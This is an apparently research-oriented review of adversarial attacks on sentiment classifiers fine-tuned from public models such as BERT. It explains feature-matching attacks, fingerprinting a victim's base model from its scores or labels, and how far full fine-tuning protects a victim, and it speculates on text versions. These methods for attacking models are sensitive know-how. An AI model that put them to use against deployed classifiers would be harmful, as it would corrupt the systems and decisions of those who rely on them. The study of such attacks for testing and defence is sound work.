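# Adversarial attacks on sentiment classifiers built from pre-trained language models

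## What is a transfer-learned sentiment model, and what would an attack on it do?

Sentiment classification means automatically deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. Film reviews have been its standard test material since the early 2000s. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (Gosai, De and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes studios that use such classifiers to gauge how audiences receive a film, and streaming services whose recommendation systems use them.

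Few developers train a sentiment classifier from scratch. Instead they use transfer learning, which means taking a published language model that someone else has trained on a large body of general text, adding a small output layer, and training the result briefly on labelled reviews. The published model is the base model (much of the literature says "teacher"), and the private classifier that a developer builds from it is the victim classifier (the "student"). Transfer learning saves a great deal of money, but it also lets an attacker download most of what went into the private classifier. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) exploited this weakness against image classifiers in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. In a text version of the attack, the attacker would first identify the base model, then use it to write positive texts that the victim classifier labels negative.

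### From a review to a label

A sentiment classifier built on BERT might be given the one-sentence review "A warm, funny and quietly moving film." Google researchers released BERT in 2018. Its smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018).

A tokeniser first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. Every word in this review is common enough to have its own entry; the tokeniser would split a rarer word into fragments. The seven words and two punctuation marks make nine tokens, and BERT adds a classification token at the front and a separator at the end, for a total of eleven. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers (the embedding) and adds to it a vector for the token's position and another for the segment of text it belongs to.

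The vectors then pass through the 12 transformer layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using information from all the others, an operation called self-attention. At the start, the vector for "moving" is the same whether the word describes a film or a van. By the last layer, it also reflects "quietly" and "film".

The classifier needs one vector for the whole review, the pooled vector $c$. BERT's usual choice is the final vector at the classification token; some developers average the vectors of all the tokens instead. The output layer is a matrix $W$ with one row per label. It turns $c$ into two raw scores, the logits, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

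$$z = Wc, \qquad p_{\text{pos}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{pos}}}}{e^{z_{\text{neg}}} + e^{z_{\text{pos}}}}$$

Most implementations also add a constant to each logit. If the review had logits of −1 for negative and 2 for positive, for example, $p_{\text{pos}}$ would be about 0.95. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, since $p_{\text{pos}} = 1/(1+e^{-(z_{\text{pos}}-z_{\text{neg}})})$. The label flips when that difference changes sign, so an attacker must reword the review to move $c$ across a single flat boundary in a 768-dimensional space.

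The matrix $W$ holds 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers. Everything before it comes ready-made from the base model.

Both the labelled reviews used to train the classifier and the texts used to test attacks often come from public collections. IMDB has 50,000 user reviews, half for training and half for testing, many of them several paragraphs long. SST-2 is the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has labels for the phrases inside each sentence as well as for the sentence itself. SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, most of them fragments. The labels of its official test set are secret, so attack papers usually use the 872 sentences of the development set. MR can refer to two datasets. Gosai and colleagues use the name for a 2002 set of 2,000 full reviews, while papers on text attacks generally mean a 2005 set of 10,662 single sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes.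 Text length matters to an attacker because swapping two words changes more than a quarter of the running example but very little of a typical IMDB review.

### What the developer trains, and what stays as it was

Wang and colleagues sort transfer learning by how many of the base model's layers the developer freezes, or holds fixed during training. Feature extraction freezes the whole base model and trains only the new output layer, full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and a third option freezes only the lower layers. Their small face recognition experiment shows why developers reuse models. With 10 images for each of 65 people, a classifier built on a public face model reached 93.47% accuracy, while the same architecture starting from random weights did little better than guessing.

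Feature extraction is the best case for the attacker because the vector $c$ for a given review is then exactly the same in the victim classifier and in the base model. Anyone who has downloaded the base model can compute $c$ if they also know how the developer pools the token vectors. With BERT, the attacker can't assume the pooling method. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, which gives a developer who freezes BERT a reason to pool in some other way. They tested frozen features only on tagging names in text, where the best variant had an F1 score of 96.1, against 96.4 for full fine-tuning. Because the task was different and that variant used a two-layer recurrent network on top instead of just an output layer, we can infer little from this result about how well frozen BERT would classify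 film reviews.

The BERT paper recommends full fine-tuning for sentiment, which takes three passes over the training data at a very small learning rate and at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. The resulting classifier labelled 93.5% of SST-2's test sentences correctly. Fine-tuning keeps the tokeniser and architecture but changes the weights, so the base model's vector for a review is at best an approximation of the victim model's.

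Other methods add a few new parameters and leave the old ones unchanged. Adapters are small trainable layers inserted between frozen ones. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, replaces a frozen weight matrix $M$ with $M + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin trainable matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, $B$ and $A$ together have 12,288 parameters, compared with 589,824 in $M$. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA for models of 1.5 to 2.7 billion parameters, because fully fine-tuning them takes more computing power than many developers have.

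Prompt-based tuning turns sentiment classification into a fill-in-the-blank task. The developer appends "It was ___." to the review and classifies the sentiment by whether the model assigns a higher probability to "great" or "terrible". Some developers then train all the model's weights using this template. Others freeze the model and train only a few extra input vectors, called a "soft prompt".

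| Method | What the developer trains | Base model's weights | Internal vector for a given review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extraction | Output layer | Unchanged | Same as in the base model |
| Adapters, LoRA | Small added parameters, usually with an output layer | Unchanged | Different |
| Soft prompt | Extra input vectors | Unchanged | Different |
| Full fine-tuning | Everything | Changed | Different |

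The LoRA classifier in the middle rows contains the exact public weights, but its correction changes the output of the layers where it is added, and therefore of every layer after them.

### How developers build sentiment systems in 2025 and 2026

A developer can now label a review's sentiment without training a classifier, by prompting a large language model. Recent comparisons report conflicting accuracy results, but they do not suggest that prompting will fully replace fine-tuned classifiers, which would leave attacks on those classifiers of only historical interest.

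Fine-tuned and prompted models perform similarly on two-way film sentiment. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares three fine-tuned models of the BERT family with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which is still the newest in its line. On IMDB, the best prompted system had an F1 of 96.5, against 94.8 for the best fine-tuned model. On SST-2, fine-tuned BERT and Claude tied at 94.4, while GPT-4o reached 90.5 with examples in the prompt and 87.0 without. The SST-2 training, validation and test portions add up to 67,349 items, the size of the official training set, so the test items appear to be phrases from that set. If fragments of the same sentence appeared in both the training and test portions, that would inflate the fine-tuned models' scores.

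Studies that include a neutral class disagree on whether fine-tuned models beat prompted ones. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?*, tested models on Turkish shop reviews with three labels. A fine-tuned Turkish BERT reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for Qwen3 32B, the best prompted model that answered every item. When they removed the neutral reviews, both models reached about 90%. Their prompted models were all fairly small and had public weights. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025), in *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, included larger commercial models and found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, also with three labels. For finer emotion labels, *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) calls the matter "still debated"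 but says the evidence favours fine-tuned models.

Fine-tuned models have a clearer advantage in price and speed. Valdes Gonzalez estimates that a million IMDB requests cost $12 to $33 with fine-tuned models and at least $843 with prompted ones. In a topic-labelling test by Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, the fine-tuned model took 0.02 seconds per text and GPT-5 took 5.5 seconds. They conclude that fine-tuned models remain the practical choice for bulk labelling, and they recommend a hybrid in which a large model labels the training data and a small one learns from it. (They call the large model the "teacher", but Wang uses that word differently.) A middle option is to fine-tune a lightweight large language model. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) reports that, on financial texts, a Llama 3 model remained competitive with earlier systems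 after fine-tuning on only 10% of the data.

These studies compare accuracy and price, but they don't measure how many deployed systems use each design. Still, a business that scores millions of reviews has a strong reason to fine-tune a small public model. The attack needs a system of this kind because the attacker must be able to download the base model, which isn't possible when the classifier is a closed commercial model with a prompt.

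### Adversarial texts and the attacker's view of the classifier

An adversarial text is a text that someone has altered so that a classifier changes its label although a human reader would not. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's label and $h(x)$ for a human reader's. The attacker starts from a review $x$ that both call positive and looks for an altered version $x'$ with

$$f(x') = \text{negative}, \qquad h(x') = \text{positive}.$$

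Many attempts fail the condition on $h$. Replacing "quietly moving" with "barely moving" may well flip the label, but it also flips the reader's opinion, so the classifier has made no mistake. If replacing "film" with "picture" flipped the label, the result would be an adversarial text, because the reader's opinion would stay the same.

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and all the weights, and can compute how each token affects the logits. With score-only access, the attacker submits texts and gets back probabilities. Replacing "funny" might lower the positive probability from 0.95 to 0.81, so the attacker learns that the word matters even though the label hasn't changed. With label-only access, the attacker sees "positive" before and after the replacement and learns much less. Many papers call both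 score-only and label-only access "black-box", even though they differ greatly in difficulty. Turbal and colleagues ran two attacks that need different kinds of access. A2T ranks words by gradients and so needs the weights, while TextFooler ranks them by deleting each in turn and measuring the effect.

A fine-tuned classifier always computes probabilities, and its owner decides whether outsiders see them. Valdes Gonzalez notes that commercial language-model services typically return only a label, or a likelihood that can't be compared between providers. A website that publishes only an average over thousands of reviews reveals less than either.

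The word "transfer" has two meanings here. In transfer learning, a developer reuses a trained model for a new task. An adversarial input "transfers" when someone makes it against one model and it also fools another. The second kind of transfer can occur without the first. For instance, an attacker may query a victim model many times, train a surrogate (a stand-in classifier) on the answers, and attack the surrogate in the hope that the same inputs work on the original. In the attack discussed here, the attacker hopes that inputs made with the base model will fool the victim classifier because the classifier inherits from that model. Turbal and colleagues use "transfer learning" more narrowly, to mean fine-tuning on one labelled dataset and then on another. They found that this extra stage of training often makes models easier to attack (for BERT on a gender-bias dataset, the share of attempts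 that succeeded rose from 43.6% to 55.8%). This result is not a comparison between models that have a public base and models that lack one.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker has and wants. In this one, the base model is public and the attacker has white-box access to it. The victim classifier is private. The attacker knows that it sorts reviews into positive and negative, but doesn't have its weights or training data and can send it only a few queries. For their image attack, Wang and colleagues allowed as few as one query when the attacker already knew the base model and which layers were frozen, and a few more to find those out. The attacker aims to change the classifier's label from positive to negative on texts that people still read as praise.

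The base model is also the unaltered version its makers released, which excludes the poisoned downloads that Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) study in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*.

The motive for such an attack is mostly conjecture. The obvious candidate is review manipulation, but a rival who wants to lower a film's automated score can simply write a bad review. Writing praise that the classifier scores as negative would be worth the effort only where somebody checks the reviews. A moderator might remove a burst of hostile reviews but leave up friendly ones that the software counts as hostile. Someone who handles other people's reviews, such as a translator or a syndication service, could also make small edits that the original writers would never notice. Both cases are hypothetical. The fake reviews that Gosai and colleagues mention as a neglected problem are machine-written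 opinions, and a fake review can serve its purpose without fooling any classifier.

The method could also be used in the opposite direction, to make a classifier label complaints as praise, and anyone selling something has a more obvious motive to do that. In the near term, the most likely users are probably the owners of sentiment classifiers and the researchers who test them, who would count a positive review labeled negative as an error.

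## How did the original attack on image classifiers work, and where did it fail?

Wang and colleagues attacked classifiers that recognise faces, irises, traffic signs and flowers. Their attacker takes a source image and a target image, such as photographs of two different people, and makes very small changes to the source until the base model's internal numbers for the two images are similar. A victim classifier built on the same base model then tends to identify the altered photograph as the second person. This is a base-only attack because the attacker makes the altered image using only the base model, without querying the victim.

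The attack nearly always worked on victim models built by feature extraction. It mostly failed on a fully fine-tuned flower classifier, which suggested that full fine-tuning protects a model. One experiment in the 2018 paper and later experiments weaken that conclusion.

### Copying the target's internal representation

Write $T_K(x)$ for the numbers that layer $K$ of the base model outputs for an image $x$. These numbers are the image's internal representation at that layer. Given a source image $x_s$ and a target image $x_t$, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'_s$ that solves

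$$\min_{x'_s}\ \lVert T_K(x'_s) - T_K(x_t)\rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x'_s, x_s) < P.$$

Here $d$ measures how much the image has changed and $P$ is the distortion budget. Wang and colleagues measured change with DSSIM, which compares the structure of two images and matches human perception better than a sum of pixel differences. DSSIM is 0 for identical images, and they set $P$ between 0.003 and 0.01 depending on the task. They judged by eye that changes of this size were unnoticeable. When they used Euclidean distance instead, with a similar success rate, the altered faces often had visible "tattoo-like" patterns.

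The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a layer $K$, ideally the deepest one that the developer froze.
2. Run the target image through the base model and record $T_K(x_t)$.
3. Compute how each pixel of the source image affects the distance between the two representations, and adjust the pixels to shrink it. A penalty of $\lambda \cdot \max(d - P, 0)^2$ discourages changes that exceed the budget.
4. Repeat the adjustment 2,000 times, which takes about two minutes on one graphics card, and send the result to the victim.

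The attacker needs only the base model, the source image, and one example of the class they want the victim model to output. In a sentiment version, the target example would be a negative review.

Suppose the developer froze every layer up to $K$ and the attacker achieves an exact match. The victim computes its label by applying its remaining layers, which we can write as a function $g$, to the output of layer $K$. Since $T_K(x'_s) = T_K(x_t)$, it follows that

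$$g(T_K(x'_s)) = g(T_K(x_t))$$

for any $g$ at all. The victim must give the altered image whatever label it gives the target image, however thoroughly the developer trained the layers above $K$. Some networks have shortcut connections that skip over layers, but the argument still holds for them if $K$ is the end of a whole block of layers.

This targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns the target's label. Wang and colleagues also ran a non-targeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. For each source image, they tried five target images and kept the altered version with the closest match. For a sentiment classifier with two labels, the two criteria for success are the same, because each review has only one wrong label.

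### How close the match has to be

A small distortion budget rarely allows an exact match. Wang and colleagues relied on experiments to determine the effect of the remaining error, but for feature extraction we can calculate how large the error can be before the attack fails, because the output layer is linear.

Let the base model have $N$ layers, and let $v = T_{N-1}(x_t)$ be the target image's final feature vector. The altered image has the vector $v + e$, where $e$ is the matching error. The victim's output layer computes a logit $z_j = w_j \cdot v + b_j$ for each label $j$, and it gives the target image the label $t$. The target's margin over a rival label $j$ is

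$$m_j = z_t - z_j = (w_t - w_j)\cdot v + b_t - b_j > 0.$$

For the altered image, this margin becomes $m_j + (w_t - w_j)\cdot e$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is never lower than $-\lVert w_t - w_j\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert$. The altered image therefore receives label $t$ whenever

$$\lVert e\rVert < \min_{j \neq t} \frac{m_j}{\lVert w_t - w_j\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the target's feature vector to the nearest decision boundary. For example, if a two-label classifier gives a negative target review logits of 1.5 for negative and −1.5 for positive, the margin is 3. If $\lVert w_{\text{neg}} - w_{\text{pos}}\rVert = 2$, the distance is 1.5, so any matching error shorter than that guarantees the negative label.

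The attacker can't calculate this threshold without the victim's output layer, but can improve their odds by choosing a clear example of the target class, which probably lies far from the boundary. The condition is also stricter than necessary, since an error parallel to the boundary does no harm, however large it is.

If the developer retrained some layers above $K$, those layers can magnify the error before it reaches the output layer. If they stretch distances by a factor of at most $L$, the tolerable error at layer $K$ is the earlier threshold divided by $L$.

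### Success fell as developers retrained more of the base model

For each of the four tasks, Wang and colleagues built victim models using several transfer methods and attacked the most accurate one. They measured targeted success on 1,000 random pairs of source and target images, and non-targeted success on 1,000 source images. The victim models had classified all the source images correctly before the attack.

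| Task | Base model | Layers the developer retrained | Victim's accuracy | Targeted success | Non-targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | VGG-Face | Output layer only | 98.55% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises (1,000 people) | VGG16 | Output layer only | 88.27% | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | VGG16 | Last 6 of 16 | 96.16% | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers (102 types) | ResNet50 | All | 95.59% | 1.1% | 37.25% |

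The ordering fits the matching argument. The face and iris victim models compute exactly the same final features as their base models. For traffic signs, the attacker can match layer 10, but any remaining error then passes through six retrained layers. For flowers, the attacker computes every match using weights that the victim model no longer has.

These four rows are not a controlled comparison, because the tasks also differ in their images, number of labels and distortion budgets, and they do not all share a base model. The 100% figure for irises is especially weak evidence, because non-targeted success stayed near 100% whichever layer the attacker matched. Wang and colleagues explain that the iris classifier was so sensitive to noise that almost any disturbance changed its prediction.

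Changing the attacked layer while keeping the victim the same gives better evidence. On the face classifier, targeted success was above 88.4% when the attacker matched layer 13 or deeper, and it fell to 1.2% at layer 10 and below. Shallow layers represent lines and edges, which are hard to copy from another image when only a small distortion is allowed. On the traffic-sign classifier, success peaked at layer 10, the last one the developer had frozen, and declined at both shallower and deeper layers. An attacker who doesn't know which layers the developer froze can therefore start at the deepest layer and work down, checking the success rate on a few test images.

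Developers with little data can't easily avoid the attack by retraining more layers. With 50 training images per person instead of 90, the face classifier was 19.1% accurate when two extra layers were retrained, compared with 97.69% for feature extraction.

### Attacks that use the base model's own output layer or no target at all

An image model usually comes with an output layer for its original task, such as sorting photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A simpler attack is to make an ordinary adversarial image that fools this layer, in the hope that it also fools the victim. Wang and colleagues tried this with a strong white-box method by Carlini and Wagner, but fewer than 0.3% of the images fooled the victim in any of the four tasks. The researchers attribute the failure to the victims' new output layers, whose decision boundaries differ from those of the original layer.

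*Headless Horseman* (2020) reports a much better result for this kind of attack. The victim model was an ImageNet model with frozen features and a new output layer for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The attacker didn't know the classes or how many there were. For each image, the attacker picked an ImageNet category that the base model already ranked fairly high and altered the pixels to push the image towards it. The victim's error rate rose from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.38%, so about half of the increase came from the victim's general sensitivity to noise.

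The two papers may disagree because their methods change an image by different amounts. Carlini and Wagner's method seeks the smallest change that crosses the base model's decision boundary, which may leave the final features almost unchanged. The *Headless Horseman* attack keeps altering the image within a fixed limit on pixel changes. Neither paper tests this explanation, and their tasks also differ. Still, the 0.3% figure doesn't hold for every attack through the base model's output layer.

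A different approach does without the target image. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, craft an image that drives one number in the base model's final feature vector to about 1,000 and keeps all the others at or below zero. If that number is $a$ and sits in position $i$, a victim with two labels computes logits of roughly $W_{1,i}\,a$ and $W_{2,i}\,a$. The difference between them is

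$$(W_{1,i} - W_{2,i})\,a,$$

which grows with $a$ until the softmax function reports near-certainty for one label. The attacker can't tell in advance which label will win, but a single query reveals it.

Face classifiers that recognized five people assigned one of the five names to 87.82% of these images with more than 99% confidence, compared with 12.60% of photographs of strangers. A conventional attack that queried the victim classifier reached 76.12% and needed about a million queries. The attacker needed 48 images on average to trigger all five names, and 413 to trigger all the names in a classifier with twenty people.

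Rezaei and Liu set no limit on how much the attack could distort an image, and it can start from a blank one. Such images can get past a face lock, but they don't show that someone could alter a particular photograph without a viewer noticing. The attack also depends on feature values that no natural image produces. The largest value Rezaei and Liu saw for a real face was 47.22. When they lowered the target value from 1,000 to 50, the attack almost never worked, and even at 200 only 0.27% of the images succeeded.

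### Identifying the base model from the victim's scores

All of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the base model. Wang and colleagues designed a test for base identification that works on victims built by feature extraction. Such a victim computes its logits as

$$z = W\,T_{N-1}(x) + b.$$

For each candidate base model, the attacker uses the same optimisation as before to craft an image whose final feature vector is as close as possible to all zeros. If the candidate is correct, the first term vanishes and the victim's output depends only on $b$, the constants in its output layer. These constants were nearly equal across labels, so the victim assigns almost equal probability to every label. An image crafted for the wrong base model doesn't make the first term vanish, and the victim usually assigns much higher probability to some labels than to others.

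They measured this evenness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. For $c$ labels with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_c$, it is

$$G = \frac{1}{2c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\sum_{j=1}^{c} |p_i - p_j|.$$

$G$ is 0 when all $c$ labels have equal probability and $(c-1)/c$ when one label has all the probability. Five of the seven victim classifiers in this experiment sorted flowers into 17 types, so their maximum is 16/17, or 0.941, which is also the median Wang and colleagues report for ordinary test images. For a classifier with two labels, the maximum is 0.5, which leaves a smaller range for separating right from wrong candidates.

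The test clearly separated the seven candidates. With ten crafted images per candidate, the average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right base model and above 0.44 for every wrong one. The suggested cut-off is 0.1. The test also distinguished two releases of Google's InceptionV3 that had the same architecture but different weights, with a coefficient below 0.075 for the right release and above 0.751 for the wrong one.

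The attack failed to identify the base model for the traffic-sign and flower classifiers, the two victims whose developers had retrained more than the output layer. The coefficient was above 0.839 for every candidate. An attacker who gets only high values can't tell whether the right base model is missing from the list or the developer used another training method. Wang and colleagues point out that their attack is less effective in either case, so the attacker can look for an easier victim.

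They then tested identification and attack together on classifiers built from the tutorials of three machine-learning services. The identification test found the base model every time for classifiers built by feature extraction. The attack then succeeded on 96.5% of attempts with Google's tutorial, 99.4% with Microsoft's and 88.0% with PyTorch's. Microsoft's tutorial recommended full fine-tuning, but they used feature extraction instead for this test.

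### Identifying the base model from labels alone

The Gini test doesn't work on a service that returns only labels. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) solved this problem with pairs of inputs. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph $x$ and, starting from plain grey, builds a second image $x'$ such that $T(x') \approx T(x)$ in one candidate base model. The second image can look like noise to a person. If the victim uses that base model, its features for the two images are nearly the same, and by the margin argument it will usually give them the same label. If it uses a different base model, the features usually differ and the labels agree much less often.

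The attacker sends a set of pairs for each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest share of matching labels. If that share is below a threshold, the test is inconclusive. For $c$ labels, the threshold is $1.5/c$ or 0.3, whichever is larger.

Chen and colleagues tested 126 victims, which covered seven base models, six tasks and three designs for the new layers on top. With 100 pairs per candidate, or 1,400 queries for seven candidates, the test identified the base model of every victim. It did the same with 50 pairs per candidate, but its success rate fell to 95.24% with ten pairs and 39.68% with one.

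The test was less reliable when none of the candidates was correct. It wrongly matched a candidate to five of 18 victims built on a model outside the candidate list, and to five of 36 classifiers trained from scratch.

The signal was weaker on two-class tasks, which matters for sentiment classification. On a task with 100 labels, pairs made for the base model VGG19 matched on 4% to 13% of attempts when the victim's real base was the similar VGG16. On a task that separates dogs from cats, the same mismatched pairs matched on 66%, 76% and 86% of attempts for three victims. VGG16 still scored higher each time, but the threshold for two labels is 75%. If VGG16 had not been among the candidates, VGG19 would still have passed the threshold for two of the three victims.

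Accidental matches are common because a classifier may give the same label to most images it can't recognise. Chen and colleagues therefore added a stricter version of the test. It discards the matching pairs that carry the most frequent label and accepts the result only if at least

$$\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{1}{\alpha} \right\rceil$$

pairs remain, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of being misled by a classifier that assigns labels at random. For $\alpha = 0.01$ this is seven pairs. With two labels, the attacker thus needs at least seven matching pairs for each label. All 126 identifications passed when the attacker started from 100 photographs. When the attacker started from random noise, the original test was right for only 82 victims, and 41 results passed the stricter version, all of them correct.

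Partial fine-tuning generally made identification less accurate. Chen and colleagues retrained the last one to five blocks of layers. The correct candidate's lead shrank most for three base models that use batch normalisation, a step that rescales features using running averages. Those averages shift towards the new data during fine-tuning, which can alter the features considerably. The results for four and five blocks are hard to compare with the others because they cut the learning rate a hundredfold in those cases to keep training stable.

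The test also had difficulty telling closely related models apart. When the candidates included clean base models and tampered copies fine-tuned from them, the test identified 15 of 27 victims built on the clean models and 19 of 27 built on the copies.

All of these experiments used images. Chen and colleagues think the same strategy could identify language models such as BERT and GPT-3, but they left that for later work.

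### Fully fine-tuned victims are not always safe

Wang and colleagues describe their attack as "ineffective for Full Model Fine-tuning", but later evidence shows that this claim is too broad. How well full fine-tuning protects the victim model depends on how far it moves the model's features from those of the base model.

We can extend the earlier margin argument to cover this. Let $V(x)$ be the victim's final feature vector after fine-tuning and $T(x)$ the base model's. By the triangle inequality,

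$$\lVert V(x'_s) - V(x_t)\rVert \le \lVert T(x'_s) - T(x_t)\rVert + \lVert V(x'_s) - T(x'_s)\rVert + \lVert V(x_t) - T(x_t)\rVert.$$

The first term on the right is the error that the attacker minimises. The other two terms measure how far fine-tuning has moved each image's features. The attack succeeds whenever the sum is below the victim's margin threshold. It can also succeed above the threshold, for instance when fine-tuning moves both images' features in the same direction.

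In the 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues followed the PyTorch tutorial to fine-tune every layer of a ResNet18 to distinguish ants from bees, and their targeted attack still succeeded in 87.4% of attempts. They suggest that the weights stayed close to those of the base model because training lasted only 25 passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.001. Their flower classifier was trained for 150 passes at a learning rate ten times higher.

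Part of the contrast comes from the number of labels. A targeted attack on the flower classifier had to produce one specific label out of 102, while any error on ants and bees counted as a success. The flower classifier's non-targeted rate of 37.25% is therefore a fairer comparison for the 87.4% on ants and bees, though the gap is still large. BERT is usually fine-tuned with three passes at a very small learning rate, which looks more like the ants-and-bees case, but learning rates aren't directly comparable across such different networks.

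Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020), in *Renofeation*, tested full fine-tuning more systematically. They attacked ResNet-18 classifiers for five tasks with a version of Rezaei and Liu's method that limited how much each pixel could change. They also trained networks with the same architecture from scratch and attacked those. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that the networks misclassified after the attack.

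| Task | Feature extraction | Full fine-tuning | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | 96.06% | 89.36% | 5.99% |
| Human actions | 92.49% | 73.75% | 5.82% |
| Indoor scenes | 88.95% | 54.75% | 6.73% |
| Bird species | 96.47% | 50.33% | 6.14% |
| Flowers | 86.40% | 14.07% | 3.00% |

Each pixel could change by up to 40% of its full range, compared with about 3% in *Headless Horseman*, but changes this large hardly affected the networks trained from scratch (last column). Most of the success on the fine-tuned victims must therefore come from what those victims inherited, not from the size of the changes. A person would probably notice the alterations, though, so we can learn little about stealthy attacks from the table's percentages.

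Chin and colleagues also found that the attack succeeded less often the further the victim was from the base model, in either weights or features. The dog-breed images are a subset of ImageNet, which the base model had been trained on, so the model needed little change in fine-tuning. Flowers were the safest task, as in 2018, but a training method that deliberately keeps the victim's features near the base model's raised the attack's success rate on them from 14.07% to 43.65%. Some of the weakness carries over even without copying the weights. When the researchers started from random weights and trained the victim to imitate the base model's features, the attack succeeded on 7.28% to 60.83% of images, depending on the task.

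The highest success rates on fully fine-tuned victims come from Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*. They return to matching a target image, which they call the "threat image", but they train a separate network to produce the alterations. Given any photograph, this network outputs a small pattern that moves the photograph's features towards those of the threat image. Its training balances two goals:

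$$L = 2\,\lVert E(x_{\text{adv}}) - E(x_t)\rVert_2 + \lVert x_{\text{adv}} - x\rVert_2,$$

where $E$ is the base model, $x$ the original photograph and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the altered one. When the victims used frozen features, average targeted success ranged from 60.83% to 100% across nine combinations of attacker's and victim's data. The attack also worked on frozen features from CLIP, a much larger model trained on images and text. For six base models that they fine-tuned fully, the averages ranged from 84.26% to 100%.

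These fine-tuned victims were easy to attack in some respects. The base models were small networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with the victims' task, STL10. Lei and colleagues attribute the result to how little the base model's weights change during fine-tuning. They don't give the learning rate or length of that fine-tuning, so it's hard to compare their victims with the 2018 flower classifier.

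Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much the attacker gained from having the right base model. The researchers made alterations with one base model and tested them on victims that used the frozen features of eight others, all with the same architecture and pre-training images but different training methods. The average success rate was between about 56% and 81%, depending on which base model the attacker used. Some of the success on fine-tuned victims may therefore come from similarities among all networks of this kind. Separating the two effects would require attacking fine-tuned victims with the wrong base models too, but the researchers ran that comparison only on frozen ones.

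## Can an attacker tell which language model lies under a sentiment classifier?

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have identified the base model of a sentiment classifier from its labels or probabilities. In the published experiments on identifying language models, the investigator could read text the model generated, which a sentiment service does not return.

The two image tests, Wang's Gini test and Chen's paired inputs, are a starting point. We infer how each would behave on a two-label text classifier from the arithmetic and from the way BERT works, but no experiment has tested these inferences.

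### The Gini test with two labels

Wang and colleagues looked for inputs that make a classifier spread its probability evenly over all the labels. A sentiment classifier has only two probabilities, $p$ and $1-p$, so the Gini coefficient reduces to

$$G = \frac{|2p-1|}{2},$$

which can't exceed 0.5. The cut-off of 0.1 then corresponds to any $p$ between 0.4 and 0.6. In the image experiment, every wrong candidate averaged above 0.44, and a two-label classifier reaches that value only when it gives one label a probability of at least 94%.

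The narrower range might not ruin the test. If texts made for a wrong base model got probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their coefficients would average 0.25, and ten texts would usually be enough to distinguish that average from one near zero. A bigger risk is a classifier that is unsure about anything that doesn't read like a review. It would give gibberish a probability near 0.5 whichever base model the attacker had used, so every candidate would seem to match.

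The more serious obstacle is that the test needs an input whose final feature vector is all zeros. BERT ends each of its layers with layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a vector to have mean 0 and variance 1, and then multiplies and shifts each entry by trained constants:

$$h_i = \gamma_i n_i + \beta_i, \qquad \frac{1}{768}\sum_i n_i = 0, \qquad \frac{1}{768}\sum_i n_i^2 = 1.$$

The normalised vector $n$ therefore always has length $\sqrt{768}$, or about 27.7. For $h$ to be zero, every $n_i$ would have to equal $-\beta_i/\gamma_i$, so these ratios would need to have mean 0 and variance 1. Trained constants would satisfy this only by coincidence. If the developer averages the vectors of all the tokens, the average can be shorter, but to make it zero the attacker would need a text whose token vectors cancel out.

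### Fitting the output layer instead

An attacker who sees probabilities doesn't need the zero vector. If the developer froze the base model, the victim's log-odds are a linear function of the pooled vector $c(x)$:

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = u\cdot c(x) + b,$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two rows of the output matrix and $b$ the difference between the two constants. For a base model with 768 features, that leaves 769 unknown numbers. The attacker could send 1,000 ordinary reviews, compute $c(x)$ for each with a candidate base model, fit $u$ and $b$ on 800 of them, and predict the log-odds of the other 200. The right candidate should predict them almost exactly. A wrong candidate should predict them only roughly, because any good language model can tell praise from complaint but no two represent it in quite the same way.

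This test needs no crafted text, and a successful fit would also give the attacker the victim's output layer. It has three weaknesses. It takes a thousand queries, far more than the handful the threat model allows. If the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the log-odds become very imprecise near 0 and 1, where most reviews fall. And once a developer has fine-tuned the base model, the relation is no longer exactly linear for any candidate, so the attacker can only look for the best fit. It is not known whether the right base model would still fit best by a clear margin.

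### Paired texts and one-bit answers

If the service returns only labels, the attacker has to fall back on Chen and colleagues' input pairs. In each pair, the second input is built to have the same features as the first in a candidate base model. This test doesn't need a zero vector, so layer normalisation doesn't prevent it.

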